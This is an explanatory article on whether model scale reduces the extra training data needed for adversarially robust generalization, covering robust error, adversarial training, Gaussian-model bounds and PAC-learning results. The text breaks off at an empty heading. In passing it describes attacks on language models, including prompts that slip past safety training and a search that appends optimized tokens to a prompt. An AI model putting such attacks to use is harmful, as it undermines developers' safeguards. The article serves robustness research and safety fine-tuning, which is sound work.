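# Does Model Scale Reduce the Extra Data Needed for Robust Generalization?

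## What is robust generalization, and what would it mean for scale to reduce its data cost?

Robust generalization is a model's ability to give correct answers on new inputs even when an adversary has altered them to mislead it. Ordinary generalization is weaker, requiring correct answers only on new inputs that nobody has tampered with. The distinction grew out of computer security, where spam filters and malware detectors face opponents who edit a message or program until it evades detection. In the 2010s, researchers found the same weakness in neural networks that classify images. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023) gives the familiar example of a stop sign with small alterations that a model mistakes for a speed sign. Large language models are similarly vulnerable to prompts that get past their safety training.

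Robustness can require more training data than ordinary accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple Gaussian model of data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). Models have since grown enormously, and a large model might need less of this extra data because it has already learned a great deal from pretraining. But "needs less" has at least five meanings, and a result can satisfy one while contradicting another, so they need to be defined first.

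### Standard error and robust error

Let $f$ be a classifier that maps an input $x$, say an image, to a label. A probability distribution $D$ generates pairs $(x, y)$ of inputs and correct labels, both for training and afterwards. The standard error of $f$ is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, unaltered input:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{std}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y\,].$$

Robust error depends on what the adversary may do. The perturbation set $B(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the adversary may submit in its place. The running example here is a small change to every pixel. If an image is a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ is a small number such as 0.03, then

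$$B(x) = \{\,x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \rho \ \text{for every pixel } i\,\}.$$

The adversary may shift all the pixels at once, each in its own direction, but none by more than $\rho$. A person would usually not notice. The robust error is the probability that at least one allowed alteration produces a mistake:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,\exists\, x' \in B(x) : f(x') \neq y\,].$$

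An input counts as an error if the model misclassifies even one of its allowed alterations, which are too many to list. The unaltered image also belongs to $B(x)$, so robust error cannot be lower than standard error. If $B(x)$ contains only $x$, the two are equal. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) uses this special case to compare robust learning with ordinary learning.

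Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 new, unaltered images and would mislabel another 350 if each were altered in some allowed way. Its standard error is 5% and its robust error is 40%. Experimenters often report the attack success rate instead, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after an attack. An attack that found every weakness would succeed on 350 of the 950 correctly classified images, or about 37%. Real attacks miss some weaknesses, so a measured attack success rate gives only a lower bound on robust error.

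The formula also keeps the correct label $y$ fixed while the input changes, so it assumes that no allowed change to the input alters the right answer. This assumption is safe for tiny pixel shifts but needs checking for text, where a few added words can turn one request into another. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) designed two of its tasks so that the attack could not change the label, and checked a random sample of attacked examples by hand for the others.

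The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which states what the adversary may alter, how much, and with what knowledge of the model. Xiong and colleagues describe three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker can use everything about the model and its training, a grey-box attacker has partial information, and a black-box attacker sees at most the model's predictions. The size of a perturbation can be measured by the largest change to any pixel (as above), the number of pixels changed, or the overall Euclidean distance. Low robust error under one threat model does not guarantee low robust error under another. For example, a classifier that withstands every shift of 0.03 per pixel may still fail on a rotated image.

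### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine its outputs, to lower an average loss $L$ that measures how wrong the outputs are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on altered inputs instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

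The inner maximization, the attack, holds $\theta$ fixed and searches the perturbation set for the version of $x$ on which the current model performs worst. The outer minimization, the defence, is an ordinary training step on the altered inputs from that search. The search then runs again, because alterations that fooled the model before the update may no longer fool it.

For images, the usual search is projected gradient descent. It computes how the loss would change with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\rho$ from its original value. After several repetitions, the model trains on the altered image with its correct label. Each repetition needs its own pass through the network, so with a seven-step search, a training step takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. Text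 consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can. One attack that Howe and colleagues use appends ten tokens to the prompt and improves them by one substitution at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ such endings, too many for any search to try them all.

In practice, we can average only over a training set, not over the whole distribution $D$. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) treats adversarial training as an attempt to minimize robust error on the training examples. A model can have low robust error on those examples and still have high robust error on new inputs. The difference between the two errors is the robust generalization gap, and adding training examples is the obvious way to try to close it.

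### How many examples?

Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. In the version Hanneke and Shaeiri use, it is the smallest number of examples with which some learning method, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of examples, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust error attainable in a chosen class of classifiers. The guarantee must hold for every distribution $D$. Schmidt and colleagues instead fixed a particular distribution and asked how many examples it requires, and the answer need not be the same. Experiments measure only how many examples one training method needed on one dataset, and a better method might need fewer.

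A model needs $n_{\mathrm{std}}(\varepsilon)$ examples to reach a standard error of $\varepsilon$, and $n_{\mathrm{rob}}(\varepsilon)$ examples to reach a robust error of $\varepsilon$. The extra data needed for robustness can be measured as either the difference $n_{\mathrm{rob}} - n_{\mathrm{std}}$ or the ratio $n_{\mathrm{rob}}/n_{\mathrm{std}}$, and one can grow while the other shrinks.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and three kinds of scale

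Few developers now train a classifier from scratch. Most start from a pretrained model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio during pretraining, which takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular job by training it further on much less data. The model's prior knowledge is what it encodes about the job before fine-tuning. When researchers measure the sample complexity of a fine-tuned model, they count only the fine-tuning examples, not the pretraining data.

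"Scale" can refer to the number of parameters, the amount of pretraining data, or the computation spent on training. Their effects are hard to separate because computation increases with both parameters and data. The language models in the Pythia family range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all of them were trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. Comparing Pythia models therefore varies parameters and computation together while holding data fixed. The later Qwen2.5 family was trained on 18 trillion tokens. If a Qwen2.5 model were more robust than a Pythia model of similar size, the cause could be the data, the computation or the training recipe, but not the number of parameters.

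Sample efficiency also differs from compute efficiency. A model is sample-efficient if it reaches a given error with few training examples, and compute-efficient if it does so with little computation. Suppose that a model with 100 times the parameters needs a fifth of the attacked examples. Each example takes about 100 times as much computation to process, so the total computation for these examples rises about twentyfold, and the larger model is more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. If both models saw the same pretraining data, though, the larger one also took about 100 times as much computation to pretrain, so its robustness training is only about a fifth as large relative to pretraining. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines a safety "burden" as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to reach a fixed target, and compares its growth with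 the growth of a stated budget. Whether scale has made robustness more efficient depends on the resource, method, target and budget chosen.

### Five things "reducing the cost" could mean

The table below uses invented numbers to compare a small model with five imaginary large ones, labelled A to E to match the five meanings. For each model, robust error halves with every additional fixed-size batch of attacked examples until it reaches a floor.

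| Model | Examples for 10% standard error | Examples for 10% robust error | Ratio | Robust error at the start | Examples per halving | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 | 6,000 | 10 | 80% | 2,000 | 5% |
| Large A | 100 | 3,000 | 30 | 80% | 1,000 | 5% |
| Large B | 300 | 1,500 | 5 | 80% | 500 | 5% |
| Large C | 400 | 4,000 | 10 | 40% | 2,000 | 5% |
| Large D | 600 | 6,000 | 10 | 80% | 2,000 | 1% |
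| Large E, with 300,000 unlabelled images | 150 | 1,500 | 10 | 80% | 500 | 5% |

**(a) The absolute number of robust examples falls.** Large A needs 3,000 attacked examples where the small model needs 6,000, which saves money for whoever pays for them. The gap between the robust and standard requirements also shrinks, from 5,400 examples to 2,900.

**(b) The ratio of robust to standard examples falls.** This is not true of Large A, whose ratio triples because scale halves the robust requirement but cuts the standard requirement to a sixth. In general, suppose the standard requirement shrinks as $N^{-s}$ and the robust requirement as $N^{-r}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The robust requirement falls whenever $r > 0$, but the ratio changes as $N^{s-r}$ and falls only if $r > s$. Large B meets this stricter condition. An experiment that counts only attacked examples cannot distinguish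 Large A from Large B, because it does not measure $s$.

**(c) Robustness starts higher but improves at the same rate per example.** Large C begins at 40% robust error, one halving ahead of the small model. Both models' robust error halves with every 2,000 examples, so Large C needs 2,000 fewer examples whether the target is 20% or 5%. This head start might not exist under a different attack. The rates are the same only in proportional terms, since the first 2,000 examples take 40 percentage points off the small model's robust error and 20 off Large C's.

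**(d) The lowest reachable robust error falls.** At a 10% target, Large D needs as many examples as the small model. It reaches a 2.5% target with 10,000 examples, while the small model cannot reach that target with any number of examples. A study that uses only one easy target would miss this benefit.

**(e) Other resources replace labelled data.** Large E needs a quarter of the labelled examples, but only when it also uses 300,000 unlabelled images that someone had to gather and process. The substitute could also be more parameters or more computation. The exchange may be well worth making, since unlabelled images are often cheap and labels are not, but the total resources required could still go up.

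### Why the distinction matters for safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is further training that teaches a pretrained language model to decline or handle harmful requests as its developer intends. An ordinary example pairs a plainly worded harmful request with a suitable reply. An attacked example disguises the request, perhaps inside a story or behind a string of odd tokens. People must write the disguise, red-teamers (testers who look for inputs that make the model misbehave) must find it, or a search algorithm must use computation to find it. The perturbation set is far vaguer than a limit on pixel changes, because nobody has a list of all the ways to rephrase a request. A low rate of harmful replies is not a sufficient target, since a model that refused everything would reach it. Canale therefore proposes including a cap on over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests, in the target.

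A developer who has seen larger models learn ordinary refusals from fewer examples might shrink the whole safety dataset in proportion. If the new model resembled Large A, the developer would keep a sixth of each type of example. The 100 ordinary examples would be enough, but the 1,000 attacked ones would leave robust error at 40%, four times the target. Testing the model only on plainly worded requests would not reveal the problem.

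## Why would robust generalization need more data?

The small model in the invented table needed ten times as many examples to reach a robust error of 10% as to reach a standard error of 10%. A gap like this can arise when a classifier adds up thousands of weak clues, each barely better than chance. Its ordinary accuracy can be high because the errors in the clues mostly cancel, but an adversary who can shift every clue slightly in the wrong direction makes the errors accumulate. To withstand that, the classifier must know much more precisely which way each clue points, and it can learn this only from data or prior knowledge. Schmidt and colleagues proved versions of this claim for two artificial data distributions and then looked for the same gap in real images.

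### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

The first distribution consists of two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one for each class. An unknown vector $\theta$ with $d$ coordinates marks the centre of class $+1$, and $-\theta$ marks the centre of class $-1$. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and its input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent standard normal noise. The length of $\theta$ is about $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate has size 1. The adversary may shift each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, the limit written as $\rho$ in the pixel example above. The target error stays fixed at 1%.

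The noise level $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, so each coordinate is very weak evidence of the class. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma$ a little over 6, the sign of a typical coordinate indicates the right class only about 56% of the time.

Even so, a single training example is enough for 1% standard error. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a weight vector $w = yx$, and classifies a new input $x'$ by the sign of the inner product $\langle w, x'\rangle$. For a new input of class $+1$, the signal is $\|\theta\|^2 = d$. The largest noise term is the inner product of the training example's noise and the new input's noise, which has typical size $\sigma^2\sqrt d$. If $\sigma^2$ is a small enough multiple of $\sqrt d$, this noise is a small fraction of $d$ and rarely flips the sign.

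The adversary can lower the score far more than the noise can. It moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Those weights come from one noisy example, so they are mostly noise of size $\sigma$, and the total reduction is of order $\varepsilon\sigma d$. In high dimensions this is much larger than the signal $d$.

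Averaging over $n$ examples, with $w = \frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$, reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, obtain the sample requirement by comparing the signal $d$ with the adversary's gain from the remaining noise, $\varepsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$. The signal is larger only when $n$ exceeds something of order $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples suffice for 1% robust error when $\varepsilon$ lies between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, provided the noise is low enough. Below that range, robustness needs no extra data, since one example already gives 1% robust error. With 10,000 coordinates, the range starts at $\varepsilon = 0.025$.

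### Why a better algorithm or a larger network would not help

Perhaps averaging is just a poor way to learn a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound. If $n$ is below a constant times

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$

then every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-\tfrac1d)$. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer has a robust error of $\tfrac12$, so below this threshold nothing does noticeably better than ignoring the input. The bound covers every kind of classifier and allows unlimited computation.

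The proof treats $\theta$ as random, with each coordinate drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, written $\theta\sim N(0,I)$. The learner knows this prior but not the particular $\theta$. Multiplying each training input by its label turns all $n$ examples into noisy copies of $\theta$. Let $\bar z$ be their average. Since the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, so is the posterior, which describes what the learner can infer about $\theta$ from the examples. Its centre is

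$$m = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}\,\bar z.$$

As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of class $+1$ form a cloud around $m$, and new inputs of class $-1$ form a cloud of the same shape around $-m$.

Suppose the adversary subtracts $m$ from every input of class $+1$ and adds $m$ to every input of class $-1$. Both clouds are then centred at the origin and coincide. Given everything the learner has seen, an altered input carries no information about its label, so any rule for labelling it is wrong half the time on average. The adversary can make this shift whenever no coordinate of $m$ is larger than $\varepsilon$.

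It remains to see how often that happens. Each coordinate of $m$ is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sqrt{n/(n+\sigma^2)}$. This gives the bound in its exact form:

$$\text{expected robust error} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\Pr\!\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n+\sigma^2}}\;\max_i |v_i| \le \varepsilon\right],\qquad v\sim N(0,I).$$

The largest of $d$ standard normal values is usually about $\sqrt{2\log d}$. So while $n$ is well below $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2/\log d$, even the largest coordinate of $m$ stays within the adversary's limit. Substituting $\sigma^2$ of order $\sqrt d$ gives the stated threshold.

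The true centres are far enough apart for robust classification. A typical coordinate of $\theta$ has size 1, four times the largest shift in the upper bound, and a classifier that knew $\theta$ would have almost no robust error. The difficulty comes entirely from having to estimate $\theta$. The learner's estimate $m$ is small only because a few noisy examples give little information about $\theta$.

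The adversary in this proof is also weaker than the definition of robust error allows. It computes one fixed shift per class from the training examples, without using the classifier, so the same shifts defeat every classifier trained on those examples. Schmidt and colleagues connect this to transferability, the observation that alterations made to fool one neural network often fool others.

The prior is the most important assumption for the question of scale. $N(0,I)$ is uninformative, meaning it gives no indication before training of which way any coordinate of $\theta$ points. Under that assumption, the bound holds for networks of every size, so adding parameters cannot push the data requirement below it. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the bound might be avoided if real data are less noisy than the model assumes, or if the algorithm has prior information about the correct $\theta$.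 Pretraining could supply such information, and an informative prior changes the numbers in this example considerably.

### How large is the gap in numbers?

The theorems describe growth rates but leave the constants loose, so a numerical example helps. The one below uses the papers' formulas but does not come from any of the papers. It assumes $\sigma^2 = 0.4\sqrt d$, $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and a target error of 1%. This value of $\sigma^2$ is close to the highest at which one training example still gives 1% standard error.

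Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give a formula for the robust error of any linear classifier on Gaussian data. In this setting it reads

$$\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{rob}}(w) = \Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{\langle w,\theta\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\|w\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $w$. The numerator is the average score minus the most the adversary can take away. The denominator is the standard deviation of the score.

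Let $q$ be the share of the variance of $\theta$ that $w$ explains, meaning the squared correlation between their coordinates. When $w$ is the average of $n$ examples, each weight is a coordinate of $\theta$, with variance 1, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2/n$. Hence

$$q = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/n} = \frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}.$$

For large $d$, $\langle w,\theta\rangle/\|w\|_2$ is close to $\sqrt{qd}$. The ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ is close to $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, because the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. An error of 1% requires the average score to lie 2.33 standard deviations above zero after the attack, so the condition becomes

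$$\sqrt q \;\ge\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac2\pi} + \frac{2.33\,\sigma}{\sqrt d}.$$

The first term on the right is the extra requirement for robustness, and it is zero without an adversary. At $d = 10^4$ we have $\sigma^2 = 40$, and the two terms are 0.199 and 0.147. Robust learning therefore needs $q \ge 0.12$, which takes 6 examples, while standard learning needs only $q \ge 0.022$, which takes one. The classifier trained on one example has a standard error of about 0.7% but a robust error of about 75%, which is worse than always predicting the same class.

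At $d = 10^8$ the noise term almost vanishes, but the adversary's term is still 0.199, so robust learning needs $q\ge 0.046$. That share is smaller than before, but $\sigma^2$ is now 4,000, so reaching it takes about 190 examples, while standard learning still takes one. For comparison, a colour image of 58 by 58 pixels has about $10^4$ brightness values, and a 33-megapixel photograph has about $10^8$.

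| Coordinates | Standard learning | Robust learning by averaging | Robust learning by the best method | Lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 1 | 6 | 5 | below 1 |
| $10^8$ | 1 | about 190 | about 67 | about 8 |

The last column comes from the exact form of the lower bound, solved for a robust error of 1%. The bound is very weak at these sizes. With 10,000 coordinates, it does not even show that robust learning needs more than one example. One reason is that the proof counts only the cases in which the adversary can make the two classes coincide. It leaves out the many errors the adversary can cause by pushing them most of the way together.

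Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, count those cases too, and find the lowest robust error that any learner can reach with $n$ examples under the same prior. Solving their formula for 1% robust error gives the column for the best method. This method ignores every coordinate whose estimated mean is smaller than $\varepsilon$, because the adversary can erase those clues, and shrinks the other estimates by $\varepsilon$. At $d=10^8$ it needs almost two thirds fewer examples than averaging.

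In this model, robust generalization requires few additional examples at moderate sizes. With 10,000 coordinates, a learner that uses the best method needs four more than it would for standard generalization. The theorem matters because the robust requirement grows without limit as $d$ increases, while the standard requirement stays at one example.

### When thresholding removes the cost

Schmidt and colleagues' second distribution has binary features, so every coordinate of $\theta$ and of the input is $+1$ or $-1$. Each input coordinate matches the corresponding coordinate of $y\theta$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. They set $\tau$ on the order of $d^{-1/4}$, which makes ordinary learning about as hard as in the Gaussian model, and one example again suffices for 1% standard error. Their bound guarantees this at $d=10{,}000$ when each coordinate matches about 62% of the time.

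Linear classifiers need a lot of data to generalize robustly here too, at least on the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples when $\varepsilon$ is comparable to $\tau$. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds $3\tau$, which is 0.37 for 10,000 coordinates, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however much data it trains on.

Thresholding the input before classifying it removes the need for extra data. This step replaces each coordinate with $+1$ if it is zero or more and with $-1$ if it is negative. An adversary who can move each coordinate by less than 1 cannot push it across zero, so thresholding restores the original input exactly. The one-example classifier then has a robust error of at most 1% for every $\varepsilon<1$.

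These two distributions have nearly the same standard sample complexity but very different robust sample complexities. The number of examples a task needs for ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the number it needs for robustness. A network's architecture can also substitute for data. A thresholding step removes small deviations from $+1$ and $-1$, so the classifier doesn't have to learn from examples to ignore them. This works because those deviations carry no information about the class. In the Gaussian model, small differences between values are part of the signal, and the lower bound holds whatever step the designer adds.

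### The experiments on real images

Schmidt and colleagues then measured robust and standard accuracy on three image datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, which makes it easier to see whether accuracy levels off as training data increases.

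They trained convolutional networks on random, class-balanced subsets of increasing size, each containing the previous one. Some networks had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, which used projected gradient descent with 20 steps on MNIST and 10 on the other two datasets. They then attacked every network with a 20-step search at several strengths. For each subset size and attack strength, they reported the best test accuracy across all training settings and network sizes, because they were studying the dataset rather than any particular network.

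On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more training images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack. The evidence is clearest on SVHN, where robust accuracy was lower than standard accuracy and needed a much larger training set before it stopped improving.

They also tracked one wide residual network, a large convolutional design, during adversarial training on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. It learned to classify every training image correctly, even under attack, but on test images it reached 87% standard accuracy and only 47% robust accuracy. The network could therefore represent a robust answer for every training image, but about half of that robustness did not carry over to new images. On MNIST, by contrast, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

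The binary-feature model may explain the difference, since most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. To test this, Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of their MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer. The network then needed significantly fewer images for robust accuracy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its robustness nearly matched the best then known, with no change to the training algorithm. The original network could have learned the same filters, so the fixed layer only made it less flexible. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

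Unlike the theorems, these experiments cannot rule out a method that needs less data, and the thresholding layer is one such method. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has also risen a good deal since 2018. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for testing robustness, lists a model with 70.69% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. So 47% was not a ceiling for the dataset, though the improvement may come from better methods, additional data, or both.

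### What makes a distribution expensive?

Later work replaced the special assumptions of the Gaussian model with more general conditions. Dan and colleagues dropped the prior on $\theta$ and allowed any noise covariance and many kinds of perturbation, including limits on Euclidean distance. They studied excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds the best attainable. Their results depend on a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the distance between the class centres measured in units of the noise. Let $s$ be this ratio without an adversary, and let $r$ be the ratio that remains after the adversary has pushed the centres as close together as the limit allows. In the worst case, the excess robust error of the best method is approximately of order

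$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac dn.$$

The standard version has $s$ in place of $r$. Both errors therefore fall in proportion to $1/n$, and the adversary affects the exponential factor. To reach the same excess error, robust learning needs about $e^{(s^2-r^2)/8}$ times as many examples as standard learning. For instance, if an attack lowers the ratio from 6 to 4, robust learning needs roughly ten times as many. For an adversary limited by Euclidean distance, the factor can range from a constant to exponential in $d$, depending on the size of the perturbation and the distance between the centres.

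The ratio $r$ depends on how the signal is spread over the coordinates as well as on how strong it is. Dan and colleagues compare two class centres of length 6, with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The first has all its length in a single coordinate, and the second has $6/\sqrt d$ in every coordinate. The two problems are equally easy without an adversary, but spreading the signal out makes robust classification much harder. An adversary who can shift each coordinate by $6/\sqrt d$ erases the second centre, so no amount of data gives a robust error below one half. The same adversary barely affects the first when $d$ is large.

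Part of this gap arises because the best attainable robust error is higher than the best attainable standard error. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) removes that difference by studying data on which some linear classifier makes no errors, even under attack, and still finds a larger gap. For every learning algorithm and every $n$, there is such a distribution on which the expected robust error is at least of order $d/n$. An ordinary maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples, has an expected standard error of order $1/n$ on the same data. The number of examples needed for a given robust error thus grows in proportion to $d$, compared with $\sqrt d$ in the Gaussian model, while the number needed for the same standard error does not grow with $d$.

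In these hard cases, the adversary's allowed perturbations fill all the space between the classes, so only one boundary is fully robust. To find it, the learner needs examples near the edges of both classes, and the number it needs rises with the dimension. For ordinary accuracy, any of the many boundaries that separate the classes will do.

If there is space to spare, the picture changes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse a simple form of adversarial training in which the learner attacks each example in turn and adjusts its weights whenever the attack succeeds. Surround every possible input with all its allowed alterations, and let $\gamma$ be the largest Euclidean distance that a linear boundary can keep from these enlarged classes. If $\Delta$ is the diameter of the two enlarged classes together, the expected robust error is at most of order

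$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\gamma^2 n}.$$

The dimension does not appear in this formula, and robust learning has the same $1/n$ rate as ordinary learning. But the dimension can still affect the data requirement indirectly, because changes of size $\varepsilon$ in all $d$ coordinates add up to a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. This enlarges $\Delta$, so $\gamma$ has to grow with it for the requirement to stay constant.

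All these results concern particular distributions or families of distributions. They are compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof that robustness increases the data needed by at most a constant factor in the worst case over all distributions. This is because the proof compares the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest for ordinary learning, and these may be different distributions.

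Bhagoji and colleagues measured the distance between classes in real images, using 2,000 images from each of two classes in MNIST, in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Measured by the largest change to any pixel, the classes were very well separated. This suggests that robust classifiers exist for these pairs and that a lack of space between the classes is not what makes them hard to learn. But the favourable bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues also requires a boundary that is linear in the pixels, or in some fixed transformation of them, and that runs through the gap with room on both sides. Photographs of cats and dogs may be far apart pixel by pixel and still have no such boundary until a network has learned a suitable representation.

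## Does the extra cost hold for every kind of data?

Schmidt and colleagues proved their gap for two particular distributions. A developer rarely knows the distribution of the data, so learning theorists usually look for guarantees that hold for all distributions. For robust learning, the best guarantee of this kind used to require exponentially more examples than ordinary learning. Two proofs from 2026 reduced the requirement to within a constant factor of that for ordinary learning.

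### PAC learning and VC dimension

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard framework for such guarantees and the source of the first section's definition of sample complexity. "Probably" means with confidence $1-\delta$, and "approximately correct" means with an error within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in a chosen class $H$ of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers or all settings of the weights in one network architecture. Here $\varepsilon$ is again the target error, not the adversary's limit. The realizable setting assumes that some classifier in $H$ makes no errors, and the agnostic setting drops that assumption.

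The number of examples depends on how flexible $H$ is. $H$ shatters a set of inputs if its members can label that set in every possible way. The VC dimension is the size $d$ of the largest set that $H$ shatters. For example, the rules that label a number positive when it lies above some cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter any single number but no pair, because no cut-off makes the smaller number positive and the larger one negative. Linear classifiers of the form $\operatorname{sign}\langle w,x\rangle$ have a VC dimension equal to the number of coordinates, so $d$ has the same value for them as in the Gaussian model.

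A finite VC dimension limits how many labellings are possible on larger sets. On $m \ge d$ inputs, the members of $H$ produce at most $(em/d)^d$ different labellings, out of $2^m$ conceivable ones. The cut-off rules, for instance, can label ten numbers in only 11 of the 1,024 ways. This makes it unlikely that a bad classifier fits a large training set by luck. Ordinary learning therefore needs a number of examples of order

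$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\ \text{(realizable)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{(agnostic)},$$

and in the worst case no learner can improve on these by more than a constant factor.

### A class that defeats adversarial training

In ordinary learning, picking the classifier in $H$ with the fewest training errors is nearly optimal. The robust counterpart, robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), picks the classifier in $H$ with the lowest robust error on the training examples. Adversarial training approximates RERM. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that RERM can fail at every sample size, even for a class of VC dimension 1.

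Their construction starts with $3m$ inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap and whose correct label is always $+1$. For every choice of $m$ of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that labels one altered version of each chosen input $-1$ and everything else $+1$. These altered versions are the classifier's bad points, and no two classifiers share any. The VC dimension is at most 1 because two bad points of the same classifier always get the same label, and bad points of different classifiers never both get $-1$.

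Now let the data come from only $2m$ of the inputs, chosen so that one classifier in the class is robust on all of them. After $m$ examples, the learner has seen at most half of these inputs. Whichever classifier it picks will fail on $m$ inputs, and it has no information about which of the unseen inputs occur in the data. On average, at least half of those $m$ inputs do occur, so the expected robust error is at least a quarter. The robust error therefore exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. More data would solve this problem, so Montasser and colleagues combined the classes for every $m$ into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, that cannot be robustly learned by picking one of its classifiers, however much data there is.

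The difficulty arises because the learner must choose a classifier from the class. A learner with this restriction is called proper, and one without it improper. The rule "always answer $+1$" would make no errors on these data, but it is not in the class. A majority vote over any three different classifiers from the $3m$-input construction gives that rule, since no two of them are wrong at the same point.

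Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner succeeds whenever the VC dimension is finite. Their learner runs RERM on small subsets of the training examples and combines the resulting predictors by boosting, which adds predictors one at a time to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The final vote uses on the order of $d^*$ predictors, each determined by on the order of $d$ examples. The number of examples in their guarantee grows with $d\,d^*$, apart from logarithmic factors.

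$d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, the size of the largest set of classifiers whose answers can form every possible pattern as the input varies. For linear classifiers it is proportional to $d$, but for some classes it reaches $2^{d+1}-1$. With $d=10$ that is 2,047, so the guarantee required about 20,000 examples where ordinary learning required 10, ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor $1/\varepsilon$. Whether robust learning needed that many examples was an open question.

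### Voting over random subsamples

Montasser settled the realizable case in August 2026 with a much simpler learner. It uses bagging, an established technique that trains many models on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Each round picks a number $t$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ of the $n$ training examples, and runs RERM on them. After on the order of $d^*+\log(1/\delta)$ rounds, the majority vote has a robust error of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$. The number of examples needed therefore grows linearly with $d$, as in ordinary learning.

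The vote can succeed even when every classifier in it is weak. In the hard cases, a single RERM classifier remains vulnerable on a constant fraction of new inputs, no matter how much data it is trained on. But different classifiers tend to be vulnerable to different alterations, and the adversary has to submit the same altered input to all of them. Montasser proves that for most new inputs, even the most damaging alteration causes only a small share of the classifiers to err.

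Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same realizable rate, published it in September, and also matched the ordinary rate in the agnostic setting. Their method, binomial bagging, forms subsamples by keeping each training example with probability one half, and runs RERM on every possible subsample. With $m$ examples there are $2^m$ subsamples, so the exact version is meant for the proof, and a practical version would use a random selection of them.

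### The counting proof

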